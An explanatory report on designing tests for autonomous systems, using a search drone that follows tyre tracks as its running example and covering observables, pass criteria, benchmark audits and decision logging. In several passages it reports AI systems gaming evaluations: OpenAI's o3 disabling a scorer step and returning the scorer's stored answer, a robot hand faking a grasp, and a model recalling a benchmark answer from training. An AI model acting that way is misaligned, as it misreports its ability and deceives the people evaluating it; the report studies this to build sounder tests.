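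The department's main remedy is to say what the system should do and leave out how, unless the how is itself a clear requirement. Engineers should also

- define which decisions belong to the system,
- use measurable goals wherever possible,
- check the requirements against one another for conflicts, and
- write down the operating constraints they have assumed.

It recommends that people with experience of testing autonomous behaviour help write the requirements, because stakeholders often unknowingly carry over assumptions from how people do the task now.

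Suppose the arm works for a technician who needs the tool within reach and nothing else on the bench disturbed. The arm chooses its path, its grip and when to give up. If it chooses badly, the tool is missing or something else has moved. A better requirement might be that within 30 seconds the tool shall lie no more than 20 millimetres from the handover point, and that no other object on the bench shall move more than 5 millimetres at any time. The testers' own two overhead cameras record both distances 50 times a second. A note states the assumption that nobody is within reach of the arm while it moves.

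Exempting the tool from the rule about movement removes the contradiction, and the phrase "no other object" closes the loophole by covering anything that might be on the bench. The arm may reach over or around obstacles, and it may brush against a heavy vice, because the vice won't move.

Whether the arm may brush against objects depends on the purpose. If the bench holds sterile instruments, contact contaminates them, and a test that relies on cameras to measure movement would pass an arm that had contaminated all of them. In that case, how the arm does its task is clearly part of the requirement. The testers need a rule about contact and a way to detect it, such as a fluorescent powder on the arm that shows under ultraviolet light what the arm has touched.

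The 5-millimetre limit can also cause a false fail if the arm slides a rag aside and nobody minds. The engineers could list objects that the arm may move. This list would also be incomplete, but its gaps would do less harm than those in the original list, which left missing objects unprotected. The limit still applies to any object missing from the new list, so the worst result is a false fail.

For larger sets of requirements, the department recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to check a specification, and ontologies, which are vocabularies that define how terms relate. If an ontology defined a tool as a kind of object, a program could find the contradiction in the original requirement without anyone building an arm. It would not reveal that the list of objects was too short, because an incomplete list contains no contradiction.

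### Outcome, constraint and process observables

The arm's requirement uses outcome and constraint observables, and a good test usually also needs a process observable. An *outcome observable* shows whether the system reached its goal, such as the tool's final position or the number of markers reported. A *constraint observable* shows whether the system stayed within a limit along the way, such as the movement of other objects or the drone's distance from the fence. A *process observable*, such as the drone's route, shows how the system reached its result, using its external behaviour or internal records.

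Roske and colleagues made an early version of this division, separating a system's mission objectives (what to accomplish) from its behavioural objectives ("how, and how not, to accomplish" it). They called for metrics and standards for both. Outcome observables cover the mission objectives, and constraint observables cover the "how not".

Setting a standard for how the system does a task is more awkward, because the buyer may rule out a better method the system could have found. Process observables let testers record the method without prescribing it, so many of them should have no threshold.

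Outcome observables alone miss any violation that leaves no trace at the end. A drone that cuts across a neighbour's land ends up in the same place, with the same ten reports, as one that stays inside the fence. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in computer science. Early proofs of correctness stated what had to be true before a program ran (*preconditions*) and after it finished (*postconditions*). This worked for programs that started and stopped predictably, but not for those that run indefinitely and react to events. In response, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic, which can express conditions on a whole sequence of states, such as "the drone is always inside the boundary".

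Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote a framework for the US Air Force Research Laboratory for licensing autonomous systems on the basis of evidence. It includes a process for defining requirements and their metrics. They note that preconditions correspond naturally to the restrictions on environment or mission that a licence would contain. For the drone, a precondition might be wind below 10 metres per second. A failure in stronger wind would then have no bearing on whether the drone deserves the licence, but testers can identify such a failure only if they recorded the wind.

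Evaluators use process observables to explain failures, since the same poor result can have different causes. Roske and colleagues divide a system into perception, decision making and execution, and ask which is responsible when performance falls short.

Suppose the drone misses 30 markers over 20 sorties. The testers work out from its position, height and camera angle that 6 markers came clearly into view. The drone failed to recognise those, which is a fault of perception. Another 20 lay off the route it had planned, which suggests a fault in its decisions. The remaining 4 lay along the planned route, but wind had pushed the drone away from it, which is a fault of execution. Better recognition software alone would have recovered at most 6 of the 30. The planned route exists only inside the drone's software, so this analysis needs access to internal records.

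Some of the three functions are harder to test than others. Roske and colleagues note that testers have ground truth for perception but none for decision making. The crew's survey records where every marker was, but testers have no equivalent record of the best place to fly next. Roske and colleagues also say that there isn't time to test decision making through execution, presumably because the system can face far more situations than anyone could stage in the field. They therefore want designers to build clear boundaries between the functions so that testers can examine each one separately.

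Process observables matter just as much after a success, when nobody has an obvious reason to check them. A drone that recognises markers and one that follows tracks can produce the same nine correct reports, but their routes look quite different on a map.

### Measures in the Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of American military systems that use AI or act autonomously. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and was evidently still in force in July 2026, when the department, since renamed the Department of War, included it with no recorded changes in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

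The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover the search drone, even if an army bought it, but its measures are still worth using.

Testers must measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. The second measure is unusual and valuable, but it is hard to apply because someone has to notice the unintended task first. If the drone spends four minutes circling a flock of sheep, no outcome or constraint observable in the weather service's requirement will show it. A record of the route will, but only if someone checks it. The manual also requires testers to document unexpected outcomes, so they can report the circling there.

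Another of its measures is how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. Testers could turn this into an observable by asking an operator, before take-off, to mark where the drone will be after ten minutes, and then measuring the error in metres. A large error matters if the operator has to step in when something goes wrong, but it isn't evidence that the drone searches badly. The experts who watched AlphaGo play move 37, for example, would have done badly at predicting it, even though the move was excellent.

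The manual requires test plans to include metrics for a system's AI models, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and to explain how testers will derive others to suit the mission. *Recall* is the share of real markers that the drone reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are correct. A sortie that barely passes, with nine correct reports and one false report, scores 0.9 on both.

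Testing the drone requires the tailored metrics because its recognition software can have an average recall of 0.9 without finding enough markers on 90% of sorties, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Recall and precision also don't account for time or the boundary.

### Choosing among candidates

The derivation usually produces more candidates than a test team can record and analyse. Four criteria help to choose among them.

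A useful observable separates good performance from bad. Testers can check this before the real trials by flying two drones whose methods they know, such as one programmed to follow tracks and one steered by a skilled searcher. An observable can distinguish two groups of runs and still be unreliable for assessing a single run, as the share of the area covered shows. If sorties spread evenly over the ranges given earlier, 15% to 45% for the tracks and 35% to 95% for genuine searches, a random genuine sortie covers more ground than a random sortie along the tracks 35 times out of 36. But with a minimum of 40%, one in six sorties along the tracks would still pass and one in twelve genuine searches would fail.

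Recording an observable should not disturb the run. A second drone that films the first may distract it or give it something to follow. Reflective tape makes markers easier to survey, but also easier for the drone to see. The crew made the same kind of mistake when they planted and surveyed the markers to establish ground truth, because they left tyre tracks that the drone could use to bypass the test.

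The system must not be able to alter the record. OpenAI's o3 disabled a step that its scorer needed for correct timing, and the robot hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked as if it was grasping the object. A sealed logger that the testers own and that has no connection to the drone's software is safer than the drone's own position log.

Finally, an observable should keep its meaning if the system's method changes. Suppose the developers fit a sharper camera and the retrained drone flies twice as high. It now sees more ground in fewer passes, and the share of the area it flies directly over falls from 60% to 30%. The search may be better, but anyone judging it by that share would conclude that it got worse. The number of packages found means the same thing at any height.

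Six candidates for the drone do unequally well on these criteria:

| Candidate observable | Separates good from bad? | Leaves the run undisturbed? | Safe from the system? | Survives a change of method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers correctly reported (outcome) | Not if tracks lead to them | Only if planting leaves no cue | Yes, if the drone has no access to the survey | Yes |
| Markers found where no vehicle has been (outcome) | Yes for tracks, though other cues may remain | Yes, if an aircraft drops the markers | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
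| Distance inside the boundary (constraint) | Yes for straying, no for searching | Yes, with a light logger | Yes, if the logger is the testers' own | Yes |
| Share of area flown over (process) | Partly | Yes | Yes, from the same logger | No |
| Share of flight within 5 metres of a tyre track (process) | Yes, but for this shortcut only | Yes, from the crew vehicle's own log | Yes, from the same logger | Only as a sign of this shortcut |
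| Confidence the drone assigns to each report (process) | Unknown until compared with the survey | Yes, if the software already stores it | No | No, because retraining may change its scale |

The second candidate is the most useful addition. It is an ordinary outcome observable recorded under a condition closer to real use, and it works even if no one has thought that the drone might rely on tracks. A drone that recognises markers should find about as many as before, while one that depends on tracks should find very few. It takes more effort, because the service has to hire an aircraft and survey the markers from the air, or wait until after the sortie to drive to them.

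The share of flight spent near a tyre track is the most precise diagnostic measure in the table, but nobody would have chosen it before suspecting the tracks. The testers can calculate it afterwards if they kept the drone's position for every second of the flight and the route of the crew's vehicle. If they kept only a summary, such as total distance flown, they would have to fly the sorties again.

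## Writing pass criteria that do not assume one method

Once testers know what they will record, they have to write a rule for deciding from that record whether a run passed. They can check a calculator against a list of right answers, but no such list exists for the search drone. Thousands of different routes would find nine markers within an hour, and a rule based on one route would fail all the others.

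Software engineers call this difficulty the *oracle problem*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the program returns "no". To score that answer, a tester has to know that years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

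People may also disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, because different engineers or users may expect different things. For example, the weather service would pass a drone that hovers two metres inside the fence, but the farmer on the other side might not.

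Even an agreed rule can be hard to test. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives examples from the British Highway Code. After overtaking, drivers should move back to the left as soon as possible but not "cut in". Learner drivers understand this, but a program needs a specific distance, which depends on both cars' speeds and the state of the road. The code also asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, so a test of that rule has to establish why the other driver slowed down.

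### Checking the final state

The simplest criterion describes how the world should be when the run ends. The drone's oracle compares the drone's reports with the crew's survey, regardless of the route flown. To avoid assuming a method, such a criterion has to accept every final state that serves the purpose. For example, the robot arm may leave the tool anywhere within 20 millimetres of the handover point, and either way round, if the technician can pick it up.

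A final-state check can miss violations that leave no trace, and it can also fail a good run because of the result's format. If the drone reports positions in degrees and minutes and the scoring program expects decimal degrees, the drone will score zero after a perfect search.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that the code ChatGPT wrote had got worse over a few months. Critics traced much of the drop to formatting around the code, which kept it from running in the test. The test measured whether the output ran exactly as delivered, which matters to someone who feeds it straight into another program but is poor evidence of the code's quality.

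### Tests that rejected correct programs

A much larger case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug report in a public software project. The model is given the report and the buggy code and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. These tests come from the change the project's own programmers made, so they were written with one fix in mind.

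OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the repair that the problem never mentioned.
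- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the problem had not asked for.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. A model that fixed the fault completely but gave its function a different name would fail. In another, the original programmers had repaired three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one.

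The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be more common. That is about 82 problems, so 16% of the full set would be flawed if all the others were sound. OpenAI also sells models that are scored on this benchmark, so it has an interest in blaming the tests. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

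A pass criterion that assumes one method can reward memorisation as well as cause false fails. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that the project had introduced a parameter of that name in a later version. Someone who had already seen the answer had a good chance of passing tests that a programmer working only from the description would probably have failed.

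OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, it audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, then a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, separately reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

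Some of these tests were too strict, but others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. A benchmark with both faults can score many runs wrongly and still produce a believable average.

### Invariants

An *invariant* is a condition that must hold throughout a run, such as "the drone is inside the boundary". Invariants catch violations that a final-state check misses. They also do not prescribe a method, because they rule out certain events and permit everything else.

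*The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, 2021) draws on ten years of testing at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had tested more than 25 autonomous systems, most of which came without a testable safety specification. Of the five commercial and defence systems the paper analyses, only an unmanned ground vehicle came with a concrete one.

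The team replayed recordings of each system's internal messages with some values altered, then looked for software crashes and broken invariants. In the ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 faults showed up only in the invariant checks. The share varied widely between systems, and in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, it was 2 of 16. Both figures come from tests with altered messages, so they don't show how often the systems would break an invariant on an ordinary mission.

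Where no specification existed, the testers took invariants from manuals or from normal behaviour. For instance, they might flag any gap between messages that was more than three times the longest normal gap. A limit like this led them to possible endless loops in the ground vehicle's software. However, it also ties the test to the system's current behaviour, so a retrained version that sends fewer messages for a good reason could fail.

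Even simple invariants are easy to get wrong. Zizyte and colleagues found that ArduPilot could exceed its speed limit while keeping its speed in each direction below that limit. With a limit of 10 metres per second, a drone that flies north at 8 and east at 8 is travelling at √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3 metres per second. Negative speeds caused violations in several systems, perhaps because a check for "less than 10" accepts minus 30.

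Pass criteria need a goal as well as invariants, because a drone that never takes off stays inside the boundary and makes no false reports. Testers therefore need both *safety* claims, about what will not happen, and *liveness* claims, about what must eventually happen. Tate and colleagues mention a result from theoretical computer science that any claim about a system's dependability splits into these two kinds.

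### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. It can express both kinds of claim, mainly with two operators. *Learning-'N-Flying* (2021), a paper on collision avoidance for drones, explains that "eventually" over a time window means a statement is true at some point in the window, while "always" means it is true at every point. One of the paper's examples requires each of two drones to be inside its goal area at some point within 6 seconds.

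For a sortie of the search drone, let *d* be its distance inside the boundary in metres, *n* the number of markers it has correctly reported so far, and *f* the number of false reports so far. With time in minutes, the pass criterion is

always[0, 60] (*d* ≥ 0) and eventually[0, 60] (*n* ≥ 9) and always[0, 60] (*f* ≤ 1).

The operators can also be nested. Zizyte and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stop completely within two seconds of someone engaging its emergency brake. In signal temporal logic, this becomes "always, if the brake is engaged, then eventually within two seconds the speed is zero".

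The logic also provides a margin, usually called *robustness*, that measures how far a run exceeded or fell short of a criterion. At any moment, the margin for *d* ≥ 0 is *d*. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, because a single violation breaks the criterion. "Eventually" takes the largest, since the criterion only has to hold once. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive margin means the run satisfied the formula and a negative one means a violation.

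The rule doesn't cover a margin of exactly zero, which a drone that reports nine markers would get for *n* ≥ 9. Since the drone reports only whole markers, the testers can write *n* ≥ 8.5 instead. The requirement stays the same, but nine markers now give a margin of +0.5.

Here are two sorties with no false reports:

| | First sortie | Second sortie |
|---|---|---|
| Markers correctly reported | 9 by minute 52 | 10 by minute 41 |
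| Marker margin | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Closest approach to the boundary | 3 m inside | 2 m outside |
| Boundary margin | +3 m | −2 m |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

When "and" joins two criteria, the combined margin is the smaller of their two margins, as the formula in *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) shows. The second sortie therefore fails, however well the drone searched. If the testers averaged the margins instead, a drone could make up for trespassing by finding more markers.

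The smaller number is harder to interpret when both margins are positive. In the first sortie it is 0.5, but half a marker can't be compared with 3 metres. Testers can report each margin in its own unit, or divide each by an amount they would consider comfortable. They should also record the spare time separately, because finishing early does not raise the margin for "eventually". The first sortie had 8 minutes to spare and the second had 19.

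The table assumes exact measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* also defines a worst-case and a best-case margin for records that give only a range of possible values. With the logger described earlier, accurate to 3 metres, the first sortie's boundary margin would lie between 0 and +6 metres and the second's between −5 and +1, so the second drone might not have crossed the boundary. The "always" also applies only to the moments the logger recorded. A drone flying at 12 metres per second travels 12 metres between readings taken once a second, so it could cross the corner of a neighbour's field without the log showing it.

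A bigger margin isn't necessarily better. A drone that stays 40 metres from the fence has a large boundary margin but may never inspect the edges of the field.

Engineers also use such formulas to control drones. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), software translates an instruction in everyday language into a formula and plans a flight that satisfies it. If no such flight exists, the software may relax the task goals but not the safety-critical requirements. This is sensible for flying the aircraft, but it would be unsafe for a test oracle to use the relaxed goals. If the search drone lowered its own goal from nine markers to six and the testers scored it against its current formula, it would pass with six. The testers need their own copy of the original formula, which the drone can't change.

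The drone's formula says nothing about its route, so it permits any search pattern, including a flight along the tyre tracks.

### Relations between runs

*Metamorphic testing* compares runs, so testers do not need to know the right answer. They change the input in a known way and check whether the result changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) gives the example of a shopping website. It is hard to check whether a product search has found everything it should, but if the tester repeats the search for one region only, every result should also appear in the original list. If the second list is longer, something is wrong, although the tester may not know what.

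Adigun and colleagues applied the technique to simulated drones. In one test, a drone flew past obstacles to a point about 100 metres away and then flew back. They first planned to require the same number of avoidance manoeuvres in both directions, but dropped this requirement when they realised that the drone might take a different route back and still be flying correctly. In the tests it most often made about 12 manoeuvres one way and 6 the other, so the original requirement would have produced a false fail on nearly every trip.

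The final relation required at least one avoidance manoeuvre in each direction. This was lenient enough to pass a trip on which the drone took 252 seconds and flew 189.5 metres to cover the 100 metres, then returned in 76 seconds. The logs showed that the outbound flight was so long because the drone kept backing away from an obstacle and approaching it again in a zigzag. The relation also allowed contact with an obstacle as long as the drone had tried to avoid one. During the tests, the drone touched a parked fire truck twice.

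Another relation compared the times of matching flights and allowed a difference of 3 seconds, but one pair differed by about 7. The researchers attributed this to an overloaded computer and raised the tolerance to 10 seconds, after which every pair passed. They may well have been right about the cause, but the new tolerance would also hide a real delay of 9 seconds. Rerunning the flights on a less busy computer would have been safer.

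For the search drone, the crew could remove three of the ten markers and expect three fewer correct reports, with no more false ones. This would expose a drone that had memorised the hiding places and reported them without looking, but not one that followed tracks to the markers and reported only those it saw. To expose the track-follower, the crew would have to leave the markers in place and rake out the tracks, which should make no difference to a drone that searches properly.

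These relations need some tolerance because no two sorties are exactly alike. Suppose a drone has a 95% chance of finding each marker, independently of the others. In two sorties with nothing changed between them, it will find different numbers of markers about 54% of the time. If the testers allow a difference of one marker, about 11% of unchanged pairs will still fail. Testers can detect a total dependence on tracks from a single pair of runs, but they need many pairs to detect a partial dependence.

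### Comparing behaviour with a model of good behaviour

Tate and colleagues propose a *normative oracle*, a mechanism that scores what a system does against a prepared standard of desirable behaviour. They compare its parts to an exam's answer key, grader and score. The most powerful version works out the ideal behaviour for each situation and measures how far the system departs from it.

A criterion that scores a drone against an answer key can easily assume a method. If the key contains the route an expert would fly, the drone loses marks for any other route, even a better one. Judging the drone by the consequences of its behaviour leaves the method open. Tate and colleagues note that an oracle can often score behaviour in hindsight without knowing the ideal response. For example, it is easy to recognise that a vehicle has got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a good path is difficult.

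In an appendix, Tate and colleagues divide these oracles into three levels. The lowest level consists of engineering checks, such as whether a circuit's voltage is within range, and the highest consists of mission results, such as obeying traffic laws and avoiding accidents. Both are fairly easy to specify. The middle level, which for a driverless car means good driving, is the hardest to specify and the most useful as evidence. A car may wait too long at a stop sign, choose a route with too many left turns in busy traffic, or brake in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. None of these breaks a law, and judging them may take an expert.

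One of their examples for learning systems shows how a criterion can assume a method without its writer noticing. The numerical weights in a learning algorithm should settle over time, so their oracle would mark a system as undependable if its weights kept oscillating, even if all its decisions so far had been reasonable. Oscillation is a useful warning to investigate, but a pass criterion based on it would fail any system that learned well in some other way.

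Developers sometimes build an oracle's check into the product. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787 in which a check for misaligned transponder data became part of the routine that corrected the misalignment. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often misalignment occurred or how long recovery took. The search drone could have the same problem if its developers added an automatic turn at the fence. It would then pass the boundary test every time, and the testers would need a new observable, such as automatic turns per sortie, to find out how often it had been about to leave.

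### Human and AI judges

When a criterion, such as good driving, is too hard to turn into a formula, testers ask people or language models to judge the run. Human judges can recognise an acceptable result that nobody foresaw, but they can also mistake an unfamiliar method for a bad one, as the commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 did at first. The weather service could reduce this risk by asking its judges whether the search left ground unexamined, rather than whether it looked like a proper search.

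A language model is cheaper and can read thousands of records, but Mughal and Bilal point out that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced and gives no reason to trust it. The model may be applying a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models and found that just over half reached their verdicts without any specification. If the developers dispute such a verdict, the testers have little basis for defending it.

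There is little evidence on these oracles' error rates. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers usually assess the oracles by how closely they resemble a known oracle. Few researchers use the more informative method of planting faults and counting how many the oracle detects.

In OpenAI's July audit, which partly compares human engineers with AI agents, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases for the kinds of fault the agents reported. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The agents may have missed more than half of these lenient tests, or the engineers may have been too strict. Nobody had an independent record of which tasks were really broken, so the figures show only how far the two groups agreed.

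In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on another audit of SWE-bench Pro, by the company Datacurve. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and asked a language model whether each program solved its task. By that standard, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong programs and rejected 24% of correct ones. If both rates hold generally, a model that solves 70% of tasks would score 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085, or about 56%.

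However, the 24% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported scores. If the tests rejected 24% of correct programs, a model that solved every task would score 76%, but the best model reached 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, the AI judge may have marked some wrong programs as correct, or the best models may have learned which details the tests check.

Datacurve also has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and reports error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for it. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check observable behaviour rather than a particular implementation. This is the right way to avoid assuming a method, but the low error rates come from Datacurve's own audit and its AI judge.

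The weather service can measure its judge's errors by mixing in sorties by the two drones it uses to check its observables, one following a programmed track and the other flown by a skilled searcher. The share of the track follower's sorties that the judge passes estimates its false pass rate, and the share of the skilled searcher's sorties that it fails estimates its false fail rate.

### Reviewing a criterion

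Before the first scored run, testers can check a criterion by asking colleagues to describe a bad run that would pass it and a good run that would fail it. They don't have to fly either one. For the drone, such a review might produce this list:

| Criterion | Bad run that passes | Good run that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 of 10 markers reported | The drone flies to hiding places it remembers | A fox carries two markers 15 metres after the survey, and the drone reports where they are now | Use new hiding places, and survey again after the sortie |
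| At most 1 false report | The drone mistakes a rock 8 metres from a marker for the marker | The drone reports two real packages left over from an old mission | Save the image behind each report, and visit every false report |
| Never outside the boundary | The drone clips a corner between two readings | The drone swerves over the fence for a second to avoid a buzzard | Take readings more often, and write a rule for emergencies |

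Because of the fox, the sortie would fail two criteria even though the drone finds all ten markers. The oracle would count only eight as found and the other two as false reports.

Each repair needs the same review. If the service excuses every crossing that the drone's software labels as an emergency, a badly trained drone could label all its crossings that way and pass. The rule should instead depend on something the testers record themselves, such as video of the bird.

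The person who wrote the criterion is badly placed to find its faults. The drone's developers have a strong incentive to think of good runs that would fail, and the crew who will have to drive to the packages have a strong incentive to think of bad runs that would pass. The testers should keep the list of these runs, because it will help them if someone later disputes the result of a real sortie. An empty list is weak evidence that the criterion is sound, since a review before the first flights would probably have missed the tyre tracks.

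## Recording how a result was reached

The pass criteria can't distinguish a drone that follows tyre tracks from one that searches the ground, so testers also need to record the surroundings, what the system did and, if possible, what happened inside its software.

### Ground truth from the testers' own instruments

Suppose a system reports a tank in some trees at 1:09. Porter, McAnally and colleagues explain in *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020) that testers who can't see into the trees can check this report only if they know where every tank on the range was at that moment. They add that testers often don't record these positions well enough, particularly in operational tests that last for days.

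The drone's markers rarely move once the crew has planted them, so surveying them once before the flight and once after is usually enough. To explain a flight, the testers also need to record conditions that change during it, such as the light, the wind and the position of the sheep. Their instruments have to be out of the drone's reach and share a clock. At 12 metres per second the drone covers 60 metres in 5 seconds, so if the camera's clock is 5 seconds slow, the testers will match every image to the wrong piece of ground.

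Ground truth should include the objects that the drone could mistake for a marker. Porter and colleagues show why with a mine detector that recognises 99 of 100 mined routes and correctly clears 95 of 100 safe ones. In a test with equal numbers of mined and safe routes, it is 97% accurate. But 69% of its alarms are correct if one route in ten is mined, and only 17% if one in a hundred is. If a survey lists ten markers and no rocks, the weather service can't use it to predict how the drone will do in stonier country.

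### Paths, timing and changed files

The drone's outward behaviour includes its route, height and speed, the direction of its camera, its battery use and the time of each report. Testers should record how these change during the run. Porter and colleagues compare such records to the yards gained on each play in American football, from which one can learn more about the coach's decisions than from the final score. If a drone reports six markers in the first ten minutes and none in the next twenty, it has probably met something that changed its search, which a total of nine markers for the whole run would not show.

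For a software agent, the equivalent is a record of its commands, the files it read or changed, its network requests and its computing time. When OpenAI's o3 returned the scorer's stored answer instead of calculating one, the very short running time was a warning sign, and a record of what the program had read would have shown where the answer came from. The record belongs on a separate machine that the agent can't write to.

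Outward behaviour has limits as evidence, because different decisions can produce the same flight.

### Cognitive instrumentation

*Cognitive instrumentation* means recording a system's internal state as it makes decisions. The Department of Defense calls it an emerging solution. Engineers build logging tools into the system to capture its sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Other tools display the data and highlight where the system was uncertain. Engineers use these tools to find out why the system acted as it did, and whether a problem came from a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

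A useful entry covers what the system perceived, what it took its situation to be, which options it weighed and which it chose. For the drone, 14 minutes into a sortie, an entry might contain

- the camera image, with one object that the software gives a 20% chance of being a marker,
- a map on which the software has marked 31% of the field as searched,
- three possible headings, each with the amount of new ground it would bring into view, and
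- the heading the drone took.

Porter and colleagues argue that the system itself has to record how it reached a result. People could not write it down fast enough, and their descriptions would be too coarse, since two moments that look identical to an observer can give the software quite different inputs. At a minimum, the system has to record the exact input and output. Early in testing nobody knows which variables matter, so the team may have to keep nearly all of them and drop some later.

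At two 5-megabyte images a second, that produces 36 gigabytes of data in a one-hour sortie. The department also lists as drawbacks the cost of building the tools, the added complexity and the possibility that the records still won't explain an AI component. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary claims have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for their testers, so a buyer should settle the rights to these records in the contract.

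Internal records come from the software under test, so they are weaker evidence than readings from the testers' own instruments. They are most convincing where they match those readings. If the drone's stored position differs from the sealed logger's by 40 metres, the testers should resolve the discrepancy before they rely on anything else in the file.

### Correct results from wrong perceptions

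Porter and colleagues distinguish between decisions about what goal to set, what the current situation is, and what to do next. Because a system can get one of these wrong and still succeed, they want testers to diagnose successes as well as failures, to find out whether a surprising success came from an excellent decision or a lucky mistake.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) compares ground truth with the system's *world model*, the stored information on which it bases its decisions. Suppose a fault in the drone's software marks a strip of gravel as searched although the camera never pointed at it. The strip contains no markers, so the drone still reports all ten. On a map of the route, the gap looks like good judgement, because a skilled searcher might also skip bare gravel. The internal record shows the strip as searched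 but holds no image of it. On another field, the service could lose two packages because of the same fault.

Sparrow and colleagues distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. In their example of an incomplete model, a car brakes badly on ice because it stores no information about the temperature. The drone's map would be incomplete if it recorded which ground the camera had covered but not how dark it was at the time. At dusk, the drone would record ground as covered even where it could not have seen a marker. Debugging wouldn't fix this, because the software needs information it doesn't have, and possibly another sensor.

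The same paper discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators had not finished their work, so its explanations were speculative. The car may have

- taken her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag,
- misjudged where she was in relation to the road,
- predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or
- recognised the danger but left the braking to the safety driver, because its alarms were so often false.

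All four cases would look the same on film of the road but would need different repairs. Only a record of the world model before and during the crash could show which repair was needed.

### Modular systems and end-to-end networks

A *modular* system has separate parts for perception, planning and control, and its engineers chose the format of the data passed between them. Testers can log the data at each handover. If the drone reports a rock as a marker, they can check whether the recognition software mislabelled it or a later part garbled a correct label. Porter and colleagues suggest working backwards through the stages and varying parts of the recorded data to locate the error.

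An *end-to-end* network is a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. Engineers can store every number it computes along the way, but Porter and colleagues say it is unclear which are worth recording. Some decisions may not exist as separate steps. A network trained on a single reward, such as markers found, may choose only its next move, without first setting a goal that engineers could log, such as searching the north-east corner.

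Modules make a system easier to inspect but not transparent. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a machine's world model is usually nothing like a person's, so testers may have to translate it before they can compare it with a survey. A module can also contain a shortcut. If the drone's recognition software was trained on photographs in which nearly every marker had tracks beside it, it may give a higher score to any object near a track. The log would record that the software recognised a marker with high confidence, but not that the track had contributed to the score.

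### Which of the drone's logs tell the methods apart

Suppose the test area is one square kilometre and the crew's vehicle left 4 kilometres of track. The ground within 5 metres of a track then makes up about 4% of the area. A drone that ignored the tracks would still spend more than 4% of its flight over that ground, because the markers stand beside the tracks. In a 50-minute flight, hovering for 30 seconds over each of ten markers would take 5 minutes. Adding 4% of the other 45 minutes gives nearly 7 minutes, or about 14% of the flight. A drone that follows tracks might spend 70% of its flight over the same ground.

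| Log | Following tracks | Searching the ground | Tells them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports compared with the survey | 9 or 10 markers | 9 or 10 markers | No |
| Distance inside the boundary | Always above zero | Always above zero | No |
| Image saved with each report | Shows a marker | Shows a marker | No |
| Share of area covered | 15–45% | 35–95% | Only outside the overlap |
| Share of flight within 5 metres of a track | About 70% | About 14% | Yes |
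| Flight along tracks that lead to no marker | Often | Rarely | Yes |
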